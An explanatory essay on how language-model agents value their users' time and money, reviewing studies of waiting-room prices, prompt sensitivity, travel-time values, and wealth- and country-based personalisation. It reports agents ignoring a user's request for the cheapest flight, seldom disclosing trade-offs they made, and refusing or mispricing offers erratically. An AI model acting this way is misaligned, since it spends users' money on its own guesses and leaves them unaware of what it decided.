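An assistant needs some idea of what an hour of its user's time is worth before it can bargain over that hour. Developers don't normally give a language model this figure, but researchers can infer it from the model's decisions, as they do with people. Cedro and colleagues did this for six models, using the waiting-room offer and three others like it. Their June 2025 preprint covered GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, and the *Communications of the ACM* published the study in 2026. Newer models have superseded all six, so the individual prices matter less now than the method and the kinds of error it revealed.

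### Four discomforts

In every scenario, the model is an assistant that makes decisions for its user without consulting them. Besides waiting for an appointment, the user might face:

- **Walking.** The appointment can move to another part of the city at a lower price. The user can only get there on foot and has nothing else to do that day.
- **Hunger.** The user is at home, has ordered food and can earn money by accepting a later delivery. There is nothing to eat in the house and the shops are closed until tomorrow, but the user is in no danger.
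- **Pain.** The user is taking part in an experiment that pays for electric shocks, which hurt but do no harm. The strength is a percentage of the most pain the user was willing to tolerate.

The researchers varied the amount of discomfort and offered between €0.10 and €1,000 for it. They put each offer to each model five times at a temperature of 1, which lets a model answer the same prompt differently on different runs. The model had to answer yes or no, so it couldn't haggle or ask the user anything.

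The largest offers in this range seem implausible in the waiting and walking scenarios, where the money is a refund of part of the price. A €1,000 refund implies an appointment that cost even more, so a model that turns it down may be reacting to how odd the offer is.

In most cases, though, the answers changed sharply from no to yes as the reward rose, so it is reasonable to speak of a price. The main exceptions were in the pain scenario, where Gemini's answers were erratic and Mixtral refused everything.

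### Turning answers into a price

To estimate a price, Cedro and colleagues fixed the discomfort at one level, such as a 60-minute wait, and made 100 offers spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that each was about 10% higher than the last. With five runs, that produced 500 answers per model. They then fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of a yes at each reward. In terms of the natural logarithm of the reward R, such a curve has the form

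P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b ln R))

The intercept a and the slope b take whatever values make the observed answers most likely. The probability is one half where a + b ln R equals zero, so the reward that the model accepts half the time is

R = e^(−a/b)

If a is −2.4 and b is 1, the price is e^2.4, or about €11. A model with this curve would accept €4 about 27% of the time and €30 about 73% of the time. If a is −12 and b is 5, the price is still about €11, but the model would accept €4 less than 1% of the time. The price therefore doesn't measure how predictable the agent is. With the flatter curve, two identical users offered €4 could easily get different decisions.

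Finally, the researchers drew 2,000 new samples from the answers, refitted the curve to each, and reported the average price and its standard deviation. For Claude and a 60-minute wait, the price was €11.09, plus or minus €0.70. That margin covers only chance variation in the answers to one prompt.

### How far the models disagreed

The table gives the estimated prices. Where a model accepted or refused nearly everything, its price lay outside the range of the offers.

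| Model | 60-minute wait | 5 km walk | 60 minutes hungry | Shock at 50% of tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €2.57 | €2.15 | €1.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €1.64 | €4.19 | €1.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | €1.82 | €4.03 | €5.93 | €1.33 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €22.25 | €23.18 | €148.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.84 | under €0.10 | over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €8.57 | €52.47 | €4.77 |

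Claude's price for an hour in a waiting room was 55 times Gemini's. Llama, Gemini and DeepSeek set fairly low prices throughout, while Claude and GPT-4o mostly set higher ones. Mixtral is hard to rank because it accepted any payment for an hour of hunger but refused every payment for a shock. Its simple average across the four scenarios is the highest, at about €253, but almost all of that comes from counting its refusal of shocks as a price of €1,000.

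An agent's price leads to a wrong decision only when an offer falls between that price and the user's own. Suppose a user wants €6 for an hour's wait. An assistant with Llama's price would wrongly accept offers between €0.96 and €6, and one with Claude's would wrongly decline offers between €6 and €11.09. The worst mistake costs the user about €5 in either case. The user would notice the unwanted waiting but might never find out about refunds the assistant declined.

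Some of the differences between scenarios look sensible. A 5 km walk takes about an hour, and Cedro and colleagues observe that five of the six models, all but GPT-4o, priced it similarly to an hour's wait. That observation doesn't fit Gemini well, because its price for the walk was 13 times its price for the wait, while GPT-4o's was four times. The gap between Gemini's prices looks small only because both were so low.

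Every model except Mixtral also put a higher price on an hour of hunger than on an hour in the waiting room. The researchers suggest that the models add a penalty for hunger. That's plausible, though a person might not rank the two this way, because the hungry user is at home and can watch a film or go to bed.

The prices for pain are harder to judge. Claude's price for a shock at half the user's tolerance was less than half its price for the wait. A shock is over quickly, and some people would probably rather have one than lose an hour, so the low price may be less callous than it seems. Mixtral's blanket refusal is also defensible if you think an assistant shouldn't agree to pain on someone else's behalf.

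### Cheap hours, free money and round sums

In the study's results, Llama and Gemini accepted waits of up to five hours for about €1, though the abstract gives an example of ten hours. For Gemini, this is roughly what a constant price of 20 cents an hour would produce. Llama's behaviour is stranger because it already required €0.96 for a single hour, so it added almost nothing for the next four, which most people would probably mind more than the first. Similarly, Llama and DeepSeek accepted about €1 for any shock below roughly two-thirds of the user's tolerance.

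Mixtral made the opposite mistake with walking. It priced a 5 km walk at €2.84, yet turned down €1,000 for a 10 km walk. A user might be able to walk 5 km but not 10, but nothing in the prompt suggests this.

In at least one scenario, each of the six models also rejected or undervalued a reward that came with no discomfort, such as €1,000 for waiting zero minutes. When the researchers asked for an explanation, the models often replied that the offer was suspicious, though a model's explanation after the fact may not be the real cause of its answer. Cedro and colleagues cite experiments in which people, too, refused free money, because they suspected a hidden drawback.

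An assistant that reads its user's messages would benefit from some suspicion, since a notification offering €1,000 for nothing may well be a scam. But a model worried about fraud should also be wary of €1,000 for a few minutes' wait, whereas the models' answers changed abruptly when the wait dropped to zero.

DeepSeek in the waiting scenario and Llama in the hunger scenario also tended to refuse rewards of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000, even where they accepted the sums around them. No sensible user would accept a little under €10 for a wait and refuse €10 for the same wait. The problem is worse because companies favour round amounts, so a real refund is much more likely to be €10 than €9.37. The logistic curve cannot show this behaviour, because it assumes that a higher reward always makes acceptance more likely.

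### What the wording of the prompt changes

Cedro and colleagues repeated the 60-minute wait test with ten changes to the prompt, most of which a real assistant could easily encounter. The largest effects came from asking for reasoning before the answer, writing in the first person and translating the prompt.

| Prompt | Gemini | Llama | DeepSeek | GPT-4o | Mixtral | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
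| Original | €0.20 | €0.96 | €1.82 | €5.32 | €7.95 | €11.09 |
| Reasoning first | under €0.10 | €0.92 | €1.51 | €3.23 | €0.55 | €10.50 |
| First person | €1.19 | €0.92 | €4.41 | €2.49 | €2.93 | €6.74 |
| French | €0.37 | €6.14 | €3.95 | €7.40 | €90.32 | €16.34 |
| Dutch | €0.52 | €1.72 | €2.59 | €10.88 | over €1,000 | €29.99 |
| Chinese | €0.70 | over €1,000 | €4.26 | €4.76 | over €1,000 | €5.94 |

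Three models would accept €4 for the hour with the original prompt, and five would with reasoning. With the first-person prompt, four would accept, because GPT-4o and Mixtral switch to accepting and DeepSeek switches to declining. In French, only Gemini and DeepSeek would accept, DeepSeek by just five cents. Claude's prices in the table range from €5.94 to €29.99, so the €0.70 margin around its original price greatly overstates how well we know what Claude would do.

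Translation raised the price in 16 of 18 cases. The cost of living doesn't seem to explain this, as the researchers point out, and no plausible difference between French and Dutch speakers would explain the rise in Mixtral's price from €90 to over €1,000. Some models may answer "no" by default when they handle a language less well. This method can't distinguish a model that puts an extremely high price on the user's time from one that refuses almost everything for some unrelated reason.

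The first-person version begins with the user asking for help with the decision, so it also changes the model's job from deciding to advising. It's hard to see why this should more than double DeepSeek's price and more than halve GPT-4o's when the user, the room and the money are the same, even if one could argue that an adviser should be more cautious than a delegate, or less.

Naming the type of appointment had mixed effects. A doctor's appointment raised most models' prices, which makes sense if a delay could matter for the user's health. Mixtral's rose from €7.95 to €31.98, but Claude's fell to €7.95. For a lawyer, GPT-4o's price rose to €8.90 and Mixtral's fell to €2.10. For a hairdresser, most prices were lower than in the original, though GPT-4o's was again higher. Llama's price stayed at €0.96 throughout, which is consistent, but an assistant should take into account whether its user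 is waiting for a doctor or a haircut.

Mentioning the user's gender changed every model's price except Llama's. For most of them, "male" and "female" produced nearly the same price. The exceptions were Gemini, at €0.76 for a man's hour and €0.30 for a woman's, and Mixtral, at €8.29 for a man's and €5.41 for a woman's.

Asking for reasoning, which developers often recommend to improve answers, stopped DeepSeek and GPT-4o from refusing free money and made Llama, Mixtral and Claude refuse it less often. It also removed most of the refusals at round sums. But the line between accepted and refused offers became noisier for every model, and all six estimated prices fell. Mixtral's price dropped by more than 90%, while the falls for Llama and Claude are within the margin of error.

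Reasoning fixed the obvious errors, but whether the lower prices are an improvement depends on the user. It made GPT-4o's price almost exactly right for someone who wants €3 for the hour. For someone who wants €12, though, all six prices were already too low, and reasoning lowered them all further.

While debugging their code, the researchers also found that changing a single space in the prompt made Gemini switch from accepting an offer to rejecting it, even at a temperature of 0, which removes most of the randomness. This smaller case is more worrying because a space has no bearing on what a user prefers.

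### Do newer models behave better?

He and colleagues put the same waiting prompt to five more recent models, with the user's country added and the offers limited to between $1 and $25. For European users, the average price of the hour ran from $6.30 for GLM-5.2 to $20.70 for Claude Haiku 4.5. That is a threefold spread, compared with 55-fold in the earlier study, but the two aren't really comparable. The new limits push every price up to at least $1 and down to at most $25, and three of the six models in the earlier study were at or below about €2. (The prices also differed by the user's country.)

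Wording still mattered. The researchers tried two paraphrases of the prompt that kept the facts the same, and the prices from GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro stayed fairly stable. Mistral Large 3 averaged between about $9 and $18 across continents with two of the wordings, but with the third it reached the $25 ceiling for all 193 countries. The weakness found among the original six models therefore persists in at least one newer model, though not in all of them. He and colleagues tested only 60-minute waits, so their results don't show whether newer models still refuse money when there is no wait.

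### Are the prices wrong?

The models accepted some rewards that Cedro and colleagues describe as unreasonably low. Most people would agree with them about €1 for ten hours. But the study had no human participants, so it didn't measure how far any model's price was from people's actual preferences.

People disagree with each other too, as the participants in the study by Białaszek and colleagues did about sums of money. An hour's wait for €0.96 might suit a student with a good book, while €11.09 might be too little for a tired parent. If six assistants have six different prices, most of them must be wrong for any particular user, but we can't conclude that any of them is wrong for users in general.

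The inconsistencies are stronger evidence because we can identify them without a human benchmark. Adding a space to the prompt doesn't change what a user's hour is worth, and €1,000 with no wait is better than nothing unless there is a catch.

### Agreement with travellers

AI models can be compared with people on a related choice, how much to pay for a shorter journey. Transport planners use the amount people will pay, called the value of travel time, to decide whether projects such as new roads are worth their cost. In *Valuing Time in Silicon*, Yan, Liu and Yin (2025) estimated this value for GPT-4o, one of the six models in the waiting-room study.

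The researchers borrowed their questions from a 2001 survey of human drivers. GPT-4o ranked 13 ways of making a drive, which differed in cost, time and whether there were trucks on the road. For example, one option was free and took 40 minutes, while another cost $2 and took 10. The researchers varied the purpose of the trip and the driver's income, sex, age and education, and collected 60 rankings for each combination. They then fitted a model in which each dollar and each minute lowers an option's appeal by a fixed amount. The value of time is the effect of a minute divided by the effect of a dollar. If a minute lowers the appeal by 0.02 and a dollar lowers it by 0.15, a minute is worth about 13 cents and an hour $8.

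On average, GPT-4o valued saving an hour's driving at $7.92. The human drivers' values, adjusted for inflation, ranged from $6.02 to $10.56, and Yan and colleagues conclude that the model's overall trade-off between time and money is very similar to people's. The $7.92 is also roughly comparable to GPT-4o's €5.32 an hour for the waiting room, although that was a different decision, about being paid to wait rather than paying to save time.

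This is less encouraging than it looks. The drivers' values in the 2001 survey were unusually low, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge, and below the figure the US Department of Transportation recommends. More importantly, GPT-4o's value depended heavily on the prices it was shown. Yan and colleagues also tried versions of the list with higher tolls. According to their regression, GPT-4o valued an hour at about $8 on the original list and about $43 on the most expensive one when the traveller was a woman in her twenties with a degree who earns $25 an hour and is travelling on business. Between those two lists, the average cost of saving an hour rose about sevenfold, and the model's valuation rose more than fivefold.

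Yan and colleagues count this as another similarity with humans, because people's valuations also rise when the options are more expensive. They compare the direction of the effect but not its size. A fivefold change is alarming in an agent that spends a user's money, whether or not people do the same. A toll company could raise the value the agent puts on its user's time by raising its prices. The match with human drivers also holds only for the original list, and another list could have produced a much worse match.

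GPT-4o also responded less to income than people do. It valued the time of a driver earning $50 an hour at $8.77, only 30% more than the $6.74 it gave for a driver earning $15. These values are 18% and 45% of the drivers' wages, whereas the human range was 14% to 26%, so the model overvalued low earners' time relative to the survey. An agent that did this with real tolls would spend too much of a poor user's money on saving a few minutes. The model valued leisure time less than business time, as expected, but the difference was smaller than it is for people.

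The experiment also gave GPT-4o the role of the driver, not the driver's assistant. A model might imitate an average traveller well but use a different standard when it decides for someone else, just as the first-person wording changed its price for the waiting room.

### Is there a stable preference to measure?

Inferring a price from a model's answers assumes that something fairly stable produces them. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, tested this assumption on models with public weights, most small enough to run on a single graphics processor. They started with versions of the Dictator Game, in which the model divided the money.

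Most models split the money about equally. Economists attribute equal splits to a dislike of inequality. Giving away a dollar reduces the gap between the two players by two dollars, so a player will keep giving until the shares are equal if each dollar of advantage bothers them more than losing 50 cents would. The models' estimated aversion to inequality was stronger than is typical for people in such experiments.

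But this apparent fairness was easy to disturb. When Cook and colleagues presented the same decision as a currency exchange, with no mention of sharing, the models kept more for themselves. Switching between the first and third person also had systematic effects. Asking a model to play a person with particular characteristics had less effect, especially with the newer models. The most direct method, control vectors, shifts the numbers inside a running model in a direction associated with some concept, and this also moved the models towards maximising their own payoff.

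The researchers then turned to job search, which is closer to an assistant's work because it involves a series of decisions. In the standard problem, a job seeker receives one wage offer at a time and either takes it or waits for another. Suppose that each week's offer is equally likely to pay €400 or €800 a week, that the job lasts indefinitely and that there is no income while searching. The next offer is worth €600 on average, so the job seeker should turn down €400 only if money a week later counts for more than two-thirds as much as money now. A series of such decisions shows how patient the job seeker is.

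In the job search, the models' answers were harder to reconcile with any consistent level of patience, and attempts to steer them were less effective. The job search measures only willingness to wait for better pay, not the burden of effort. But a real assistant may also face a sequence of offers. If it declines a refund, it might get a better one ten minutes later, so it has to decide whether to hold out as well as what the hour is worth. If models are less consistent over a sequence of offers than over a single one, the waiting-room prices, which come from isolated yes-or-no questions, may be a poor guide to what an assistant does when offers arrive in sequence.

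Cook and colleagues also found that the models sometimes recognised the experiments. Their written reasoning referred to game theory and behavioural economics, so some of their choices may have come from text about the games in their training data rather than from a general tendency. The same could be true of GPT-4o and the drivers, since economists have written about the value of travel time for decades. It's less likely for the waiting room, which isn't a textbook problem, and that may be one reason the models agreed so little about it.

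## What agents infer from who the user is

In most of the waiting-room tests, the models had little information about the user except that the user had nothing else to do that day. A real assistant usually has more, which may include the user's location from their phone, their job title from an email signature and years of receipts from their inbox. If nobody has told it what an hour of waiting is worth to this user, it can guess by assuming that the user is like other people who share these details.

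### When a guess helps

In the first example, one user would wait an hour for €3 and the other for €12, and the clinic offers €8. If the assistant is equally likely to be serving either user and can't tell which, it should accept for everyone. The €3 user then gains €5 and the €12 user loses €4, for an average gain of €0.50. If a cue such as a job title identifies the user correctly 80% of the time, accepting only when the cue points to the €3 user raises the average gain to €1.60.

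The overall improvement comes entirely from the €12 users, who now lose 80 cents on average instead of €4. The €3 users gain €4 on average instead of €5. One in five of them doesn't fit the pattern, so the assistant mistakes them for €12 users and turns down a refund they wanted.

The same cue is useless for an offer of €4. The assistant should accept that offer only if the probability that it is serving the €3 user is above 8/9, and the cue can't make it that sure. A careful assistant therefore declines the offer regardless of the cue. If an assistant instead treats the more likely user as certain, it accepts when the cue points to the €3 user, and its users lose 80 cents on average each time.

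### The price of an hour in 193 countries

A user's country is one of the easiest cues to obtain. He and colleagues, whose prices for European users appeared earlier, tested a 60-minute wait for users from each of the 193 UN member states, changing only the country. Each of the five models judged 49 offers, from $1 to $25 in steps of $0.50, under three wordings of the prompt. The team estimated the prices using Cedro and colleagues' method.

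They also fitted a line relating each model's prices to countries' GDP per person, adjusted for local price levels, and counted how many countries lay above it. The table gives both results, averaged over the models and wordings.

| Continent | Average price of the hour | Countries priced above the GDP line |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | $7.50 | 53% |
| South America | $8.70 | 24% |
| Asia | $8.80 | 28% |
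| Oceania | $9.20 | 65% |
| North America | $9.30 | 41% |
| Europe | $12.20 | 52% |

The models differed widely in how much they relied on the cue, which the averages don't show. GLM-5.2 priced the hour at $1.10 in Africa and $6.30 in Europe, nearly six times as much, while Mistral Large 3 gave $16.50 and $18.50. Mistral's figures include the wording under which it gave $25 for every country. Without Mistral, the averages are about $5.30 for Africa and $10.60 for Europe, so the European hour is priced twice as high, compared with about 60% higher when Mistral is included.

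The offers ranged only from $1 to $25, which also hides some of the differences. In a preliminary test with the same limits, GLM-5.2's price was about $13 for a user in Switzerland but below the $1 minimum for a user in Afghanistan. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached the $25 maximum for most countries under the same wording that led Mistral to reach it.

GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro seem to follow a country's average household income. He et al. measured the fit by R², the share of the variation between countries that a straight line accounts for. R² was 0.84 for GLM-5.2 and 0.82 for DeepSeek, but between 0.24 and 0.39 for the other three models. The researchers suggest that these two models may have learned the link between time and earnings in training.

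For survey-based scores of each country's patience, R² was below 0.3 for every model. This poor fit is only weak evidence of a fault in the models, even though patience might seem the more relevant quality in a waiting room. The surveys ask people about postponing money, which is different from sitting through a dull hour.

African users had the lowest prices in dollars, but these were roughly what GDP would predict. In Asia and South America, about three-quarters of countries fell below the line relating price to GDP. The share of African countries above the line is somewhat inflated, because almost all of them lay above it when Claude gave nearly everyone $25. The comparison with GDP can't show whether a model's prices are too low everywhere, because the researchers fitted the line to the model's own answers.

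Even a perfect national average would be a crude guide to one person. A lawyer in Lagos may charge more for an hour than a student in Zurich earns in a day. Two of the three wordings also gave only the user's location, without saying that the user lived there. An assistant that relied on location would put a lower price on a Swiss tourist's time once the tourist landed in Nairobi, even though the tourist's bank balance and dislike of waiting had not changed.

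Models can also underuse information about the user. Yan and colleagues found that the value GPT-4o put on driving time varied less with the driver's income than it does among people. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that reasoning models reliably chose later rewards when prompted to focus on the future, but only partly adapted their choices to a person's identity or location.

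### Should a poorer user's hour be cheaper?

He and colleagues take no side on whether these differences are fair. They accept that wages, living costs and the actual cost of a delay justify some variation, and that people could still see it as unfair to value one person's time below another's.

The argument for pricing users' time differently is that an extra euro means more to a poorer user. Economists often assume that the value of money rises with the logarithm of income, in which case an extra euro matters ten times as much to someone with a tenth of the income. Two people who find an hour's wait equally tedious would then want different sums for it, say €12 and €1.20. An assistant that required €12 for both would turn down an €8 refund that took an hour's wait, even though the poorer user would have been €6.80 better off accepting it.

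Opportunity cost supports the same conclusion, because someone on a low wage gives up less money by waiting, though this hardly applies to a user with the day free. The value of time relative to pay also varies. He and colleagues cite transport studies that put it at about a quarter of after-tax pay, and research on low- and middle-income countries that puts it at about half. If the figures are comparable, an assistant that used a quarter everywhere would undervalue the time of people in poorer countries by half.

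The more serious objection applies even when the assistant gets the user's price right. A clinic that learns that assistants accept €1.20 for poor users can offer those users €1.25 instead of €8, which leaves each of them 5 cents better off, and can choose to delay the people who accept the least. Poor users then do most of the waiting while the clinic keeps most of the savings. A low price helps a user only if the other side can't discover it or can't adjust its offer to match.

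A low price also misleads an agent that uses it to compare people. Suppose two colleagues have to meet and one must travel for an hour. An agent that minimises the total cost in euros will send the poorer one every time, even if both dislike the journey equally. The €1.20 was low because that person had little money, but the agent has treated it as a sign that their hour mattered less.

Different prices are therefore easiest to defend when an agent acts for one person, knows that person's circumstances and faces an offer that won't change. Knowing only the person's country isn't enough. An agent that uses a single price for everyone isn't neutral either, because it turns down money on behalf of the people who need it most.

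### Wealth inferred from an inbox

An assistant with access to someone's email can guess what they can afford much more precisely than one that knows only their country. *Et Tu, Brute?* tested what agents do with that information when they recommend flights, health insurance and PhD programmes. These choices trade money against comfort or quality and don't directly measure effort, although a more expensive flight may save the traveller a stop. The experiments are still relevant to effort because they show when an agent acts on a guess about its user's budget.

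Priyanshu, Vijay, Jabarian and Mireshghallah invented 32 users, all called Alex, who were either rich or poor and who also differed in employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. For flights, an agent searched 200 options from Denver to Chicago, priced from $91 to $883, and recommended five. The researchers compared the average price of the recommendations for rich and poor users who were otherwise alike.

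Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to richer users in every domain with enough valid results. The gap was largest for Claude Opus 4.8, at $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance, compared with $92 and $122 for GPT-5.5. Most of the gap came from recommending more expensive options to rich users rather than cheaper ones to poor users. Compared with agents that knew nothing about the user, agents with personal information recommended flights costing $85 more for rich users and $51 less for poor ones. For insurance, the changes were $172 and $14.

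Recommending more expensive flights to rich users could be good service, since they may well prefer a comfortable seat, and the researchers say they can't rule this out. But that explanation is much less plausible when the user asks for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash then recommended flights averaging $336 to rich users and $128 to poor ones. This $208 gap was larger than its average gap of $177 across all types of request. GPT-5 and Opus 4.8 mostly complied, with gaps of $21 and $20.

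Each of these prices is an average over a list of five, so a rich user who read the whole list might still find a cheap ticket. The user loses that chance if the agent makes the booking itself. The agents also rarely mentioned that they had weighed anything against cost.

Asking for a flight under $200 narrowed the gap more than asking for the "cheapest" one. The gap almost vanished for most of the capable models, with Gemini 2.5 Flash again the exception. The researchers suspect that an agent interprets "cheapest" relative to what it thinks the user can comfortably afford, and that "$200" is harder to interpret that way.

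Withholding the user's profile didn't solve the problem if the agent could read the inbox. In one pair of inboxes, an email headed "Your Annual Tax Filing" mentioned either $847,000 in capital gains or $31,400 in wages. With all ten emails, the gap for flights averaged about a third of what it was with the profile. For some models, the gap was much larger with only two emails than with all ten. Opus 4.8's gap was $248 with two and $59 with ten, perhaps because the other emails diluted the evidence about money.

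Blocking the financial part of the profile brought the gap close to zero, while blocking employment raised GPT-5.5's gap for insurance from $122 to $171 a month. Hiding financial data would work less well for real users. The researchers combined the five attributes in every possible way, so an executive was as likely to be poor as rich, and without the financial data the agent had no way to infer wealth. Real executives are usually rich, so a job title or an address would still give an agent a good idea of its user's finances.

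Agents don't necessarily act on what they read, however. GPT-5-nano looked up the user's finances in 87% of trials, yet its price gap for flights was only $13. The experiments also compared extreme cases, such as users with capital gains and users with eviction notices, so the gap between more ordinary users may be smaller. OpenAI said the version the researchers tested differs from its consumer shopping product, according to The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds*.

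Guesses about wealth can harm poorer users too. In *Where Should I Study?* (2025), models recommended less reputable universities to students with "low-class" profiles. The universities Mistral recommended to these students had an average reputation score 41% lower than those it recommended to students with "high-class" profiles. Many universities offer scholarships, so a student may miss a place they could have afforded because the agent never mentioned it.

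### Personalisation or stereotype?

Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, tried to separate useful personalisation from stereotype. They gave five models, including GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, lists of 100 real restaurants in US neighbourhoods and had them pick ten for users with different profiles. Customers spent more than twice as much per visit at the restaurants the models chose for the richest users as at those chosen for the poorest.

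The models also chose restaurants further from the centre of the neighbourhood for the richest users and, among adults, closer ones for older users than for younger users. They therefore seem to infer how far people will travel for dinner as well as what they will pay. But the study measured distance from the neighbourhood's centre, which may differ from the distance to the user's home.

The researchers then stated the same generous budget for every user. Eight of the 13 significant differences between groups remained, and the richest users still got restaurants that cost $13.30 more per visit than the poorest users' restaurants. Chen and colleagues see this as evidence of bias, because the differences persist when everyone can afford the same places. They may be partly right, but two people with the same dinner budget can differ in wealth, and saving $13 matters more to the poorer one. The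 remaining differences may therefore reflect a reasonable guess about money as well as a stereotype about taste.

### Agents that copy a user's tastes

An agent can rely too heavily on a person's own history, though it seems a safer basis for a guess than their income or country because it avoids treating them as a typical member of a group. *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) compared generic agents, which know nothing about the user, with personalised ones.

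Their first study used the Facebook pages that 1,000 people already followed. GPT-4o chose one page from each of 50 pairs per person, first as a generic agent with no information about the person, then as a personalised agent given their age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their posts. Compared with choosing at random from the same pairs, both agents favoured popular pages, the generic agent by 0.21 standard deviations and the personalised agent by 0.08. The personalised agent narrowed each person's range of topics more, by 0.31 standard deviations against 0.21. These effects are fairly small.

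In the second study, 348 people picked films, books and podcasts from lists of 150, and agents using GPT-5-mini picked for them from the same lists. The generic agent chose items that were much more popular than those people chose for themselves, but slightly more varied. The personalised agent chose less popular items than people did. Its choices covered as many topics as theirs but were somewhat more alike in content.

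Columbia Business School wrote in a summary before the second study that both generic and personalised agents push people towards the mainstream. The second study supported this for generic agents but found the opposite for personalised ones. The finding that personalised agents narrow a person's own range is better supported, though the effect was again small.

Matz and colleagues studied tastes, but an agent could narrow choices about effort in the same way. Suppose a user would accept €4 for an hour's wait on six days out of ten, but would rather go straight in on the other four, when they are tired. An agent that always chooses the likelier answer accepts the money every time, so it is wrong on four days out of ten even though it has learned the user's habits perfectly. A longer history won't help unless something in it shows that the user is tired today.

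## Telling the agent what the trade-off is

A user who is tired today can tell the agent so. More generally, there are four ways for users to convey how much money their effort is worth. They can write an instruction ("an hour of my time is worth about €6"), let the agent see their earlier choices, set a hard limit ("never more than 20 minutes for under €10"), or have the agent ask when an offer arrives.

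| Method | What it conveys | What it leaves open | Effort it costs the principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | A price or a general attitude | Longer waits, bad days and anything the user didn't think of | Working out what to write, once |
| Past choices | Which trades the user took and refused | The reasons, and what the user would do in unfamiliar cases | None if a record exists, otherwise a series of practice choices |
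| Hard limit | Which offers to refuse | Which of the other offers to accept | A few seconds, once |
| Question | What the user wants now, for this offer | Most later offers | An interruption every time |

The hard limit is the easiest to set and the crudest. Suppose every hour of waiting costs the user €6. Under the limit above, the agent has to refuse €8 for an hour's wait, which would leave the user €2 better off, but it may accept €10 for three hours, which would leave them €8 worse off. It may also accept 10 cents for 20 minutes, and can do so three times in a row if the limit applies to each offer separately.

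Ordinary software can enforce a limit, so it doesn't have to depend on how a model interprets a prompt. This matters because small changes in wording moved the waiting-room prices a lot. A limit also works well alongside a price. "€6 an hour, and never more than 90 minutes" protects a user for whom the second hour is much worse than the first.

### Written instructions against past choices

Keaton Ellis and Wanying Huang compared the first two methods in *Should I State or Should I Show?*. Their subjects chose between lotteries, so the experiment is about risk, not effort.

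Each subject first made 13 choices, each between two lotteries. Two choices were easy, for example because one lottery was better in every respect. Five were hard, and six tested for patterns that the standard theory of choice under risk rules out. For example, someone might prefer a certain prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but also prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller one. The second choice only divides both probabilities by four, so under the standard theory the preference shouldn't change.

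The subjects then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They could look back at their own choices and had to spend at least a minute writing. Part of their pay could depend on what the agents chose, so they had a reason to write carefully. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves, without knowing that the researchers would use these to grade the agents.

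For each of the 267 subjects in the analysis, Ellis and Huang set up two Claude Opus 4.5 agents. One received the subject's 13 earlier choices and the other the written instructions. The researchers then counted how many of the 13 new choices each agent got right, and repeated this with other kinds of information.

| Information the prediction used | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the subject | 65% |
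| Two of the subject's easy choices | 68% |
| The subject's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the subject's 13 choices | 73% |
| The subject's 13 choices | 74% |
| The 13 choices, with a standard economic model in place of Claude | 75% |

The instructions made Claude's predictions six percentage points more accurate than its guesses about a stranger, and the choices made them nine points more accurate. The three-point difference is small, about one extra correct prediction in 33, but it is half the gain from the instructions. Two choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from the hard or the pattern-testing pairs. Easy pairs reveal less because nearly everyone answers them the same way.

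The instructions Claude wrote did about as well as the choices themselves, so the subjects' preferences could be put into words, but the subjects didn't manage to do this themselves. Their instructions averaged 239 characters against Claude's 1,546, and used words like "highest" and "chance" where Claude wrote about expected value. This suggests a compromise in which the assistant drafts an instruction from the user's record and the user corrects it. The quality of the draft would depend on the model, though. When the researchers repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, it scored 71% with its own drafts and 74% with Claude's.

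Choices worked better than instructions for 46% of subjects, worse for 28%, and equally well for the rest. The advantage of choices was largest among people who often showed the patterns that the standard theory rules out, perhaps because their preferences take more words to describe. Subjects also had to pick which of the two agents would act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the better one, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. So letting users decide how to inform their agent won't reliably give each of them the better method.

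When a user's instructions conflicted with their past choices, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Marta, who told her assistant not to move her appointments but has always taken the small refund, might therefore get a different decision just by switching models.

### What carries over to effort

People have trouble describing their own preferences, and they probably have the same trouble when instructing an agent. Someone who writes "I don't mind waiting a bit" would wait only so long for a given reward, but the agent can't tell how long from those words.

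In one respect, though, instructions should work better for effort than for risk. People are used to thinking about pay per hour, so they can easily write "€6 an hour", but hardly anyone can state their aversion to risk as a number. Including an hourly rate in the instructions might have closed the gap, but Ellis and Huang didn't test this.

Past choices should work less well. In the experiment, the new lotteries closely resembled the old ones, and two of the pairs were the same with the stakes multiplied by ten. The screen showed every probability and payment. A real record of waiting is harder to interpret, because a user who refused €8 last month may have had a train to catch or may never have seen the offer.

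It also matters which choices the agent predicts. Ellis and Huang treat the subject's later choices as the truth, and note that this is harder to defend when people are impatient in ways they might not endorse. Choices about effort are one such case. Reddinger's participants wanted to postpone far more dull work on the day itself than they had planned two days earlier. An agent that learned from choices made on the day would score well by Ellis and Huang's measure but put off work its user had meant to finish.

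### Estimating a price from five answers

To use past choices without relying on a language model's impression of them, an agent can fit the same kind of S-shaped curve that Cedro and colleagues fitted to the models' answers. With the reward in euros instead of its logarithm, this logit choice model has the form

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^−λ(R − p))

where R is the reward, p is the user's price and λ sets how sharply the answers change around that price. If λ is 1, the user accepts an offer €1 above their price 73% of the time and an offer €3 above it 95% of the time.

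Suppose the record shows that, when offered money to wait an hour, the user refused €2 and €4, accepted €6, refused €8 and accepted €10. No single price fits all five answers, because the user accepted €6 but refused €8. The model treats this inconsistency as noise and estimates the price that makes the five answers most likely.
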